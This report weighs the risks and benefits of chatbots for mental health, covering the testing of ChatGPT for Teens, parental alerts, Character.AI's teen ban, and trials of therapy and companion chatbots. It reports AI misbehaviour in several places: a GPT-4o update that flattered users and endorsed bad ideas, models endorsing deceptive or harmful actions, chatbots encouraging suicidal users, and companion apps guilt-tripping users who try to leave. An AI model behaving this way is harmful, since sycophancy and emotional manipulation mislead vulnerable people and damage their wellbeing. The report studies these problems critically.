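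The evidence for the downward trend is somewhat stronger than the evidence for the totals. Between two versions of GPT-5, the failure rate on OpenAI's difficult conversations about suicide fell from 23% to 9%, a reduction of 61%. OpenAI estimated a similar reduction of 65% outside the test, which suggests that improvements on the hard cases carried over to ordinary ones. But both figures come from OpenAI, and its automated scoring may miss some failures. When clinicians compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, they found 52% fewer undesired answers. The estimate assumes that the failure share fell from 60% to 8%, a reduction of 87%. A 52% reduction would have left it at about 29% at the end of 2025, so the improvement was probably real but smaller than the estimate implies.

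Other parts of the calculation are rough too. The total of 243 million weekly users seems too high, since it would be about seven in ten Americans of all ages, and it may count people twice if they use two chatbots. On the other hand, the 0.15% figure leaves out anyone who only hints at suicidal thoughts. It also covers only ChatGPT and may be wrong for companion chatbots, whose users come for conversation and are often teenagers.

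The 4 million figure counts poor replies, and most people who get one will not be hurt by it. A conversation could count as poorly handled because the chatbot encouraged someone to die, or because it was kind but fell short of OpenAI's standard in some smaller way.

National statistics put a rough limit on how often a poor reply can lead to a death. If 1% of the 2.4 million poorly handled conversations in 2024 had led to a suicide, there would have been 24,000 additional suicides in the United States that year. But the country had about 49,000 suicides in 2024, roughly the same as in 2022, before most people had heard of ChatGPT. An increase of 1,000 could still have gone unnoticed among the usual changes from year to year. That would be about 1 death for every 2,400 poorly handled conversations.

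That limit is loose. If the true number of poorly handled conversations was a tenth of the estimate, 1,000 additional deaths would mean 1 for every 240 of them. Other causes of suicide may also have become less common over the same two years, which would have hidden a larger effect. The same calculation isn't possible for nonfatal injuries, because most self-harm never reaches a hospital and no national count includes it.

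## Checking whether the fault has been fixed

The best-known reports of harm mostly describe chatbots that people can no longer use in the same form. Adam Raine talked to GPT-4o, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate ran its "Fake Friend" test on the same model, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. Newer models may still have the fault, though, because companies reuse much of their training from one version to the next. A new version can even be worse, as GPT-5.2 was compared with GPT-5 on some questions about suicide.

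### Matching a report to a product, a version and an account

A good first check is the date of the conversations, which can be much earlier than the date of the story. For example, the lawsuit over Mathias Habib's death made the news in December 2026, but his conversations took place at least four months before OpenAI launched its version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Research papers also lag, because scoring the replies and writing up the results takes months.

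The date is usually more informative than the model's name. Companies sometimes change a model without renaming it, and they can add filters or hidden instructions to an app without changing the model. Two reports about "GPT-4o" may therefore describe products that behaved quite differently.

The protections also depend on the type of account. A 15-year-old can use ChatGPT through a teenager's account linked to a parent's, a teenager's account with no link, or an account registered with an adult's date of birth. Only the linked account can send alerts to a parent, and the account with the false date of birth may have none of the protections for teenagers.

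Suppose the parents of a 15-year-old with a linked account read about the Raine case. Their child uses the same product as Adam Raine did, but with a different model and a linked account, which OpenAI had not yet introduced when he used it. The case is still a good reason to ask how ChatGPT now behaves in very long conversations, but it is poor evidence of how often the current version fails.

### What OpenAI changed

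On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their bad ideas, and three days later it began withdrawing it. The company later said it had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the training that limited flattery. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the model did well on the formal tests, none of which measured sycophancy.

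When OpenAI withdrew the update, it restored the previous version of GPT-4o. Adam Raine had died two weeks before the update, so this was probably the version he was using at the end of his life. Someone who heard in May 2025 that the company had fixed ChatGPT's flattery could easily have thought the problem was over.

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, but many users missed the old model, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. For the next six months, two people with the same app could be using models with quite different safety records. In October, OpenAI released a GPT-5 update that, by its own estimates, handled conversations about suicide, psychosis and emotional dependence much better.

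OpenAI introduced its first parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. According to *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent and a teenager link their accounts by invitation, and the parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or switch off features such as memory. If software detects signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the situation and decides whether to contact the parent. OpenAI warned that its safeguards were "not foolproof".

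These controls do not help a teenager who has registered as an adult, so in January 2026 OpenAI began to estimate users' ages from signals such as the topics they discuss and the times of day they are active. In July it expanded the alerts to cover accounts it bans for violent activity.

ChatGPT for Teens followed on 18 August. It is a set of instructions, filters and features, not a separate product. ChatGPT switches them on when a user gives an age between 13 and 17 or the software estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised break reminders, alerts about eating disorders and a chatbot that would not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Some of this was not ready at launch; the eating-disorder alerts, for example, went live on 10 September.

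### The same prompts before and after the launch

The best public evidence on whether these changes worked is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families about technology. Its testers put a set of prompts to ChatGPT in July and early August, then ran the same prompts again between 25 August and 28 September. They sent more than 4,000 prompts in all, about half before the launch, through the consumer app using accounts registered mostly to teenagers.

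The set included 390 prompts about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical service. For those 201 prompts, the table gives the percentage of replies that contained each kind of resource on accounts registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent.

| The reply contained | Before the launch | After the launch |
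|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33 | 23 |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68 | 58 |
| A general medical resource | 46 | 37 |
| Any of these three | 77 | 74 |
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87 | 94 |

The institute's headline finding was that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals it should have made. This is correct, since 26% of replies contained none of the three resources. But 23% contained none before the launch, and on 201 prompts the difference is about six replies, which could easily be chance. Hotline referrals fell by about 20, which is harder to attribute to chance.

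The average also doesn't show how much results varied by topic. Hotline referrals fell from 63% to 3% on the depression prompts but rose from 4% to 58% on the substance-use prompts. On suicide and self-harm, which is what most parents have in mind, 88% of replies contained some crisis resource both before and after. ChatGPT therefore missed about one in eight referrals on that topic. That is much better than one in four, but 88% is still below the 95% that the institute requires.

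The institute counted a reply as a missed referral if it gave no crisis resource, even if it urged the teenager to tell a trusted adult. After the launch, 94% of replies gave that advice, so at most 6% contained neither the advice nor a crisis resource. Telling an adult is often the best thing a 13-year-old can do, but that advice is less helpful to someone like Amara, one of the institute's invented teenagers, who is 14 and lives with an abusive father.

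Some changes that look like improvements may also have had drawbacks. Replies became about half as long, which should make them easier to read in a crisis. But they also contained fewer hotlines, and the share with urgent language, such as advice to call 911, fell from 88% to 78%. Before the launch, nearly every reply to these prompts included a question, often a check on whether the teenager was in physical danger, but afterwards 13% did. Shortening the replies could explain much of this, though the institute points out that OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

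Several of ChatGPT's protections held. It generally did not give instructions for suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and it refused all the prompts for romantic or sexual role-play. In the eating-disorder conversations it recognised signs of physical danger, refused to help the teenager hide her behaviour from her mother, and repeatedly told her to see a doctor. The institute's clinical reviewers judged much of the advice in its crisis replies sound, and in some areas better than before. These results are much better than the suicide notes in the "Fake Friend" test, but the two studies used different prompts, so comparing them doesn't measure the improvement.

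Other features did less than a parent might expect. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) described reminders to take a break after 90 minutes of activity within three hours. The testers saw two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats with more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions divided among several chats, although a teenager might well use ChatGPT that way. When a tester described symptoms of psychosis and then claimed to have been joking, ChatGPT agreed to delete the disclosures from its memory, though it still recommended talking to an adult.

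The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it. A year earlier, Common Sense Media (2025) had rated it "high risk". The change in label doesn't show that ChatGPT became more dangerous, because the newer assessment includes tests that the earlier one lacked and incorporates a separate review of mental health support that had already ended in an "unacceptable" rating in November 2025. The comparison of July with September is much better evidence of change.

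The Youth AI Safety Institute lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest and several philanthropists among its funders. Its starting budget is $20 million a year, according to a CNN report published by KRDO. Common Sense Media says that funders have no influence on the research. The testers have taken money from both a foundation tied to OpenAI, which they criticised, and Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, so it is hard to say which way the money would bias them. Common Sense Media also advised OpenAI on its parental controls in 2025, when one of Common Sense Media's directors, Robbie Torney, called them a good starting point. The institute also didn't measure how often its raters agreed with each other, which is a more practical weakness.

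### The dispute over alerts to parents

To test the alerts, the institute created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account. Testers then posed as one of four teenagers in crisis, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation included explicit disclosures of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent's account received an alert.

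Four alerts did arrive during the institute's wider testing, in which testers sent hundreds of prompts from the same accounts. The two before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after it came within an hour. The institute concluded that an alert seems to depend on weeks of history rather than on how serious any one message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework could disclose a crisis for the first time without their parents being alerted.

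In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI objected that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete". It had told the institute that two accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* now mentions a delay of up to a few hours. According to the institute, the company added this only after reviewing the draft assessment, so parents who had read the page earlier wouldn't have known about the delay either.

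The institute checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Tom Siegel, who runs it, told NPR (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026) that several accounts had passed the activation period and still produced no alerts. These statements don't contradict OpenAI's, because most of the accounts may have been too new to produce alerts, and the rest may have failed to produce them anyway.

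The two explanations lead to different predictions, but only for some kinds of account:

| Account on which a teenager discloses a crisis | If only the linking delay matters | If a history of crisis talk is needed |
|---|---|---|
| New, linked an hour ago | No alert | No alert |
| New, linked two days ago | Alert | No alert |
| Months of homework, linked for months | Alert | No alert |
| Weeks of crisis conversations, linked for weeks | Alert | Alert |

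The accounts linked for less than three hours belong in the top row, where we would expect no alerts under either explanation, so they can't help us decide between the two. The accounts that did produce alerts are closest to the bottom row, which doesn't help either. The useful evidence comes from the accounts linked for more than three hours, but the institute has said only that there were "some" or "several". If there were five, and a working system would alert the parent half the time, the chance that none of them would produce an alert is about 3%. If the system would alert the parent only a fifth of the time, the chance is about 33%. Five accounts without alerts would therefore suggest that alerts are unreliable, but not that they never work without a long history.

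The institute's evidence has smaller problems too. Two of its four invented teenagers had eating disorders, but their conversations before 10 September could not have produced an eating-disorder alert. The assessment also dates the conversation behind one alert to 28 August, three days after the second round of testing began, so that account can't have had weeks of history unless the testers had been using it before the round started.

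A new test could settle most of this fairly cheaply. Testers would link new accounts, wait two days, and ask OpenAI to confirm that alerts were active. They would also need accounts with months of ordinary homework on them. They would make the same explicit disclosure on each account and then wait a week, since one of the earlier alerts took three days. About 20 accounts of each kind would be enough to distinguish a system that usually alerts parents from one that rarely does. A late or missing alert could come from either the software or the human reviewers, and only OpenAI could report whether its software flagged each conversation and what the reviewers decided.

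The argument over age prediction is similar. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, mentioning middle school and giving their age as 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched on the protections for teenagers. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's answer that a prediction can take up to two weeks and that users get weaker protections in the meantime. A three-week test would show whether the protections ever switch on. But even if the system works as intended, two weeks is a long time for a 13-year-old to use an adult account.

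OpenAI also told Fried that its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the study. The institute found that a smaller share of replies named a hotline. Both could be true. More teenagers probably use ChatGPT when school starts in August and September, so the total number of hotlines displayed could rise even if each distressed teenager became less likely to see one. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing the share of crisis conversations in which a hotline appeared, before and after the launch.

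### Character.AI

Character.AI removed the feature that had caused the trouble, open-ended chat with its characters, for users under 18. It announced the change in October 2025, after lawsuits by Megan Garcia and other parents, and set a deadline of 25 November. Until then, it limited these users to two hours of chat a day and gradually reduced the limit. Teenagers could still use the characters to make stories and videos. The company used its own age-estimation software and outside verification services to find users who had lied about their age.

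It is easier to check whether a company has removed a feature than whether it has made one safer. A parent can check within a minute whether a teenager's account still allows open-ended chat. The age check is again the weak point, because some 15-year-olds will have registered as adults with a false date of birth. The ban was already in force when Liao and colleagues found serious failures in most of their Character.AI conversations in 2026, so their results describe the chats that remain open to accounts registered as adults.

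The company later filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026) reported that Disney had agreed to buy some of the company's assets. On 2 December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for the app, the brand and the AI models. Disney gets a licence to some of the technology.

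The sale of Character.AI isn't final. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the sale includes 21 million user accounts and that state regulators object to it ahead of a court hearing in December. The company's chief executive, Colin Adams, said the new owner is committed to its safety standards, but he was speaking for the seller. The ban on open-ended chat for teenagers began as a company policy, and a new owner might relax it. Anyone relying on the ban should check it again after the sale closes.

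### What the law requires

The law now requires some safeguards. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. The company must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, publish that procedure on its website, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours in a continuing conversation that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York has had a similar but shorter law since November 2025.

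Lawyers can argue about whether a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT falls under the California definition. The law exempts software used only for purposes such as customer service, but many people use ChatGPT for both work and companionship.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well companies comply. The institute's testers weren't checking for compliance with SB 243. They saw no break reminders in their three-hour sessions, but that doesn't prove a violation, because they had divided the time among separate chats. From July 2027, companies will have to report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued. That number will be hard to interpret without a count of the conversations that needed a referral.

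### Signs that a fix is real

The most convincing evidence of a fix would be an independent retest using the same prompts in the consumer app, with results published by version. Few published results meet all these conditions. OpenAI's October 2025 figures compared versions on the same kinds of difficult conversation, but the company chose the conversations and set the standard. The institute was independent and repeated its prompts in the app, but it compared results by date, not by identified model, so nobody can tell whether the filters, the instructions or a new model caused the changes.

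If the second test uses different prompts, an apparent improvement may only mean that the test was easier. If it isn't run in the app, it may miss the filters that the company added. Results by version let a parent check whether the improvement applies to the model their child uses now, and whether it lasted through the next update.

A good retest would also add new prompts of the same kind, in case the company has corrected only the replies to the published ones. That is probably what happened if the chatbot does much better on the published prompts but not on the new ones.

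Even a sincere announcement is much weaker evidence than a retest, as the six weeks after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens showed. An announcement is more useful when the company also explains how others can check its claims. In August 2026 OpenAI began adding tests of how its models treat users under 18 to its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. OpenAI runs these tests itself, but it publishes the results for each version, so outsiders can at least see whether a new model scores worse than the last. The institute could complement these tests by rerunning its 201 prompts after each major update. If the share of replies with a crisis resource rose from 74% to above 95%, and parents' accounts linked for two days received alerts promptly, parents would have good reason to believe that OpenAI had fixed both faults.

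## Setting the benefits against the risk

Fixing a fault in a chatbot removes a reason to avoid it, but whether someone should use it also depends on how much it helps them. The news is a poor guide to those benefits. A teenager who types out her worries to a chatbot at 2 a.m., calms down and sleeps gives a reporter nothing to write about. If the conversation kept her from hurting herself, that would be even harder to report, because she may not know what she would otherwise have done.

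### Why good outcomes are hard to see

When someone dies after using a chatbot, there is a name, a date and sometimes a chat log, but a death that a chatbot helped prevent leaves no such record. Incident databases collect only harm, and satisfied users have no reason to sue. National statistics don't help either, because a rise or fall of 60 suicides a year among American teenagers would go unnoticed.

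News coverage under-reports the benefits of chatbots, but marketing and research journals probably overstate them. Companies quote grateful customers, journals more readily publish trials that found an effect, and surveys of current users miss everyone who tried a chatbot, disliked it and stopped using it.

A randomised trial is the best correction for both. Researchers assign people by chance to a chatbot or a comparison group, then measure everyone in the same way. If the comparison group gets worse and the chatbot group doesn't, the averages will differ, even though nobody can tell which individuals the chatbot helped.

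Trials are much worse at measuring rare harms. If none of 300 participants comes to serious harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 1 in 100 (roughly 3 divided by the number of participants). In a product with a billion users, that would mean 10 million people seriously harmed. Most trials also last only weeks, and many exclude the people at greatest risk. A good trial result and a lawsuit's claim about a death can therefore both be accurate.

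### Trials of purpose-built chatbots

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College had trained on examples of good therapy (*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, 2025). Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues recruited 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 Therabot, with daily prompts for four weeks and optional use for another four, and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

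Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports an average 51% reduction in depression symptoms, but that figure means little without a comparison to the waiting-list group. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review on a mental health research blog, reports that scores on a standard 27-point depression questionnaire fell over eight weeks by 7.93 points for people using the chatbot, Therabot, and by 4.22 points for people on the waiting list. The waiting-list group therefore improved more than half as much as the Therabot group. People often join a trial when they feel worst, and many then recover somewhat on their own.

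The remaining gap of 3.7 points is still substantial. Researchers usually express such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary:

d = (7.93 − 4.22) ÷ 5.96 ≈ 0.62

A d of 0.62 means that a randomly chosen Therabot user would have improved more than a randomly chosen person on the waiting list about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if Therabot had no effect. The effects at four weeks were larger for anxiety (0.84) and worries about weight (0.82).

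Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms, so hope in one group and disappointment in the other may have widened the gap. Staff also read Therabot's replies after it sent them, a protection that ordinary users, such as teenagers on ChatGPT, don't have. The staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, so there was about 1 correction for every 2,000 replies, but 1 for every 8 people. Heinz himself said that no such system was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

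A larger trial tested Kai, a chatbot that combines several kinds of therapy with open conversation. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, analysed 977 distressed Israeli university students randomly assigned to Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. On a 21-point anxiety questionnaire, the average score fell by 0.9 points with Kai and rose by 1.2 on the waiting list, so more than half of Kai's advantage came from students not getting worse. Without the waiting list, the researchers would have missed most of this effect. Students are likely to miss it as well, since someone whose anxiety stayed about the same for three months is unlikely to tell a friend that a chatbot helped.

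Kai also did better than group therapy on anxiety, but the therapy wasn't working for these students' anxiety, which rose as much as it did on the waiting list. The difference between Kai and group therapy on depression was too small to be clear. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that about 35% of each group missed the three-month follow-up. Kai's users also had human backup, because licensed clinicians reviewed conversations that the software flagged.

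Some other results are weaker than they may look. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that students who had the Flourish app felt more positive emotion after six weeks than a comparison group (d = 0.33), which is welcome but isn't a reduction in illness. In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, Van Swearingen, Hull and Sarma (2026) compared users of Ash only with their earlier selves, over their first four weeks. The Therabot waiting list shows how much people can improve in that time without a chatbot. Two of the Ash researchers list an affiliation with the company that makes it.

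The average benefit across many trials is smaller than Therabot's. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, pooled 14 trials with 6,314 participants and found an average effect of 0.30. The uncertainty range around that average, 0.004 to 0.59, only just excludes no effect. Their prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall, is far wider, from −0.85 (considerable harm) to 1.67 (a very large benefit). This width is less surprising given how much the trials differed. In one, doctors used ChatGPT to help explain a knee operation to patients.

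*Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* pooled 11 trials and found an average effect of 0.46 on depression, but with an interval that includes zero. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, found an effect of 0.40 on depression and almost none on anxiety across ten trials. Eight of those ten tested older chatbots that pick from prewritten replies. These chatbots can't make up a dangerous answer, so the results are weak evidence about both the benefits and the dangers of chatbots that write their own replies.

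### Evidence on general-purpose chatbots

Therabot, Kai, Flourish and Ash are all purpose-built, and the trials of Therabot and Kai enrolled only adults. Their results don't carry over to a 14-year-old who confides in ChatGPT or to someone with a chatbot partner on Replika. A general-purpose chatbot may well give some of the same comfort, since it can discuss the same techniques, but a family shouldn't count on that.

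One small trial did test the ordinary ChatGPT app. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, studied 147 adults who weren't receiving psychiatric treatment. For three weeks, one group talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, another used a therapy app called ChatMind, and a third used neither. Depression scores fell more in the ChatGPT group than in the group with no chatbot (d = 0.44), and the ChatMind group improved about as much (d = 0.47).

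This result is tentative. On a second depression questionnaire, the ChatGPT effect was only 0.12, which could easily be chance, and neither anxiety nor general well-being clearly improved. Kuta and colleagues treated the ChatGPT comparison as exploratory and did not correct for testing four outcomes, so one might look good by luck. The trial also used GPT-4o, which has since been retired. Still, participants used the consumer app without a clinician watching, which makes this trial closer to real life than the Therabot one.

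There is little other evidence. Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, reviewed 66 studies of general-purpose models doing tasks such as diagnosis and treatment support. Only 7 followed live use, and the other 59 used invented cases or existing records. Leung and colleagues judged the evidence too uncertain to support routine unsupervised use, particularly in a crisis.

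A chatbot's popularity can't make up for the risk of harmful advice. In a 2026 paper in *Science* on sycophantic AI, Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including in cases that involved deception or harm to others. The researchers then had participants discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more candid one. Those who used the flattering chatbot were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its replies as better and were more inclined to use it again.

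The researchers measured participants' intentions, not whether they later apologised, so the effect on actual friendships may be smaller. But the experiment shows why a user's satisfaction is weak evidence of benefit. A teenager who says ChatGPT is the only one who understands her may have found real support or just a chatbot that always takes her side.

### Comfort, loneliness and dependence

Some users credit a chatbot with keeping them alive. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika (Maples et al., 2024), 30 (3%) said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. One user in the audit of Ash also wrote that an urge to self-harm had passed. There is no reason to doubt their sincerity, and if even a few of them are right, the benefit matters as much as the harm alleged in the lawsuits.

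But a suicidal crisis often passes within hours or days, and someone who was talking to Replika at the time may credit Replika for that. Maples and colleagues also couldn't survey anyone who had died. The Raine case presents the same difficulty in reverse, because nobody can know what would have happened without the chatbot. Accepting the survivors' accounts as proof while dismissing those of the bereaved families, or the other way round, is a double standard.

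*CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how chatbots treat users who grow attached to them, cites several studies that link companion chatbots to more loneliness on average and two in which chatbots relieved loneliness about as much as human contact did. Timing probably explains part of the difference, since a person can feel better right after a conversation without being any better off after a month of them.

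The best evidence for this comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a language model's internal workings to make versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People felt slightly better straight after talking to the warm versions than after the cold ones, by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, but this advantage shrank over the month. At the end, the groups showed no detectable difference in depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection.

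The researchers also assigned the topic of conversation at random. People who discussed their feelings ended the month in worse emotional health than people who discussed British politics. The difference was tiny (0.06 standard deviations), but it is the opposite of what you would expect if confiding in a general-purpose chatbot for ten minutes a day helped.

Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they became sadder about ending conversations while liking the chatbot less. This classification is based on questionnaire answers and is not a diagnosis of addiction. The pattern also occurred with the cold versions, but the warm versions produced about one additional case for every 23 people. Warm versions discussing emotional topics, which is roughly what a companion chatbot offers, produced one additional case for every 11 people compared with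 cold versions discussing politics.

A smaller trial was more reassuring about companion chatbots. Participants either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for three weeks (*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 2025). *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the two groups, 183 people in all, did not differ overall in loneliness or in their relationships with other people, and that four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. With so few people, the trial could have missed a modest effect in either direction. Participants also used the companion because they were assigned to, and someone who seeks one out at a bad time in their life may react differently. The 2026 paper also describes an audit in which five of six major companion apps tried to stop users from leaving, for example by making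 them feel guilty when they said goodbye.

The only studies of longer periods are observational. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people reported lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbots displacing time with people.

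That explanation may be right, but the study measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being all in the second survey, so people could equally have turned to Character.AI after losing friends. The association was also small. Users who used the chatbot one standard deviation more intensely than average had well-being only about 0.02 standard deviations lower through spending less time with people. Nearly two thirds of the original users didn't answer the second survey, and they may have been doing better or worse than those who did.

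The same doubt applies to the link between heavy use and loneliness in the study by OpenAI and the MIT lab, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). The researchers caution that high usage alone can't explain the outcomes. No trial has yet randomly assigned people to use a chatbot for three hours a day, and an ethics board would be very unlikely to allow one with teenagers.

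### Schoolwork, writing and information

Most people use a chatbot mainly for ordinary tasks, and the decision should also take into account the benefits of using it for them. These are easier to measure than emotional benefits, because researchers can, for example, mark an exam instead of asking how someone feels.

A chatbot's effect on learning depends heavily on how it works. Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey different kinds of help with maths practice. Students with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT did 48% better on the practice problems than students with no AI, but 17% worse on a later exam without it, apparently because they had relied on it to solve the problems. Students with a version that gave hints designed by teachers did 127% better on the practice problems, but only about as well on the exam as students who had practised without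 AI.

Other trials have found gains. Kestin and colleagues found that 194 students in a Harvard physics course learned about twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a well-taught class, and in less time. That tutor followed step-by-step solutions written by the instructors, which a child's chatbot at home doesn't have. A parent who worries about losing "help with homework" may be giving up less learning than they would guess from the finished homework, unless the child uses the chatbot for explanations and then works through problems alone.

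The evidence is more straightforward for adults at work. In a 2023 experiment with 453 professionals, Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT cut the time for typical writing tasks by about 40%, while independent graders rated the results 18% higher. But when Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave about 1,300 people descriptions of medical problems, those who used a chatbot were no better at working out what was wrong or where to go for help than those who used their usual methods, such as a search engine. The models did well when the researchers gave them the full cases directly, but people left out details or misread the answers. The models in that study are now old, though people probably still leave out details.

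### Compared with what?

The benefit measured in a trial depends on what the comparison group did, so a family's decision depends on what the person would do without the chatbot. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among university students, chatbots reduced depression by about 0.41 standard deviations compared with a waiting list or similarly light support. In two trials that compared a chatbot called MYLO with ELIZA, a very simple program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, MYLO had no reliable advantage. The two trials are too imprecise to establish whether MYLO works better, but some of the benefit may come just from putting a problem into words, which a person can also do in a diary.

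Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot improves someone's depression score by 3 points compared with doing nothing, and that a therapist would improve it by 5. If they use the chatbot during a three-month wait for the therapist, they are 3 points better off than if they had waited without it. The chatbot works equally well if they cancel the therapist because it is cheaper, but they end up 2 points worse off than if they had kept the therapist.

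If the alternative is a therapist, the evidence favours keeping the therapist. Heinz and colleagues say researchers still need to compare Therabot with a similar amount of in-person therapy. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* describes a trial in which four weeks with Woebot reduced depression about as much as a standard therapy group led by a clinician. But group therapy differs from individual therapy, and Woebot, unlike a general-purpose chatbot, was built for mental health support. A therapist can also notice that a patient has stopped eating, and must act if the patient is in danger. But using a chatbot between sessions may help if the therapist knows about it.

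Many people don't have that choice. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Therabot research, told Dartmouth that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety per available provider. A therapist who sees 25 people a week for 12 weeks each can treat about 100 a year, so one provider would need some 15 years to treat all 1,600. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that only 23% of people with depression in rich countries, and 8% in poorer ones, receive minimally adequate treatment, and that waits for mental health services average more than three months. To someone on a waiting list, a chatbot with modest benefits looks like a much better option than it does to someone who can see a therapist.

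More therapists would not reach everyone. Kuta and colleagues also cite an estimate that 58% of people with clinical-level problems don't seek professional help, often because they want to handle things alone or feel too busy. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* lists cost and stigma as further reasons. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid helplines because they fear being held in a psychiatric hospital against their will. If such a person would otherwise talk to nobody, taking the chatbot away could leave them worse off, and so could a chatbot that abruptly ends the conversation. But they would also have nobody to notice if the chatbot gave dangerous advice, so both the possible benefit and the possible harm are greatest for people with no other support.

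For a teenager, the most important alternative is often a parent. Moore and colleagues, the clinicians who described the girl awake at 2 a.m., cite a study in which 63% of teenagers and young adults who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about doing so. Some of them would otherwise have kept the problem to themselves, and the chatbot may help them. Others might have gone to a parent. A chatbot could help both groups by calming a child down for the night and encouraging her to talk to her mother in the morning. If it instead presented itself as the only listener she needs, it would make the second group worse off.

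Using a chatbot may also change whom people prefer to talk to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes experiments in which people had a conversation of about a dozen exchanges with either an AI or a human stranger. The AI gave better support only to people who had chosen it, but talking to it also changed the preferences of people who hadn't. A parent can't assume that a teenager who starts using a chatbot because nobody else is awake will go back to talking to people once they are awake.

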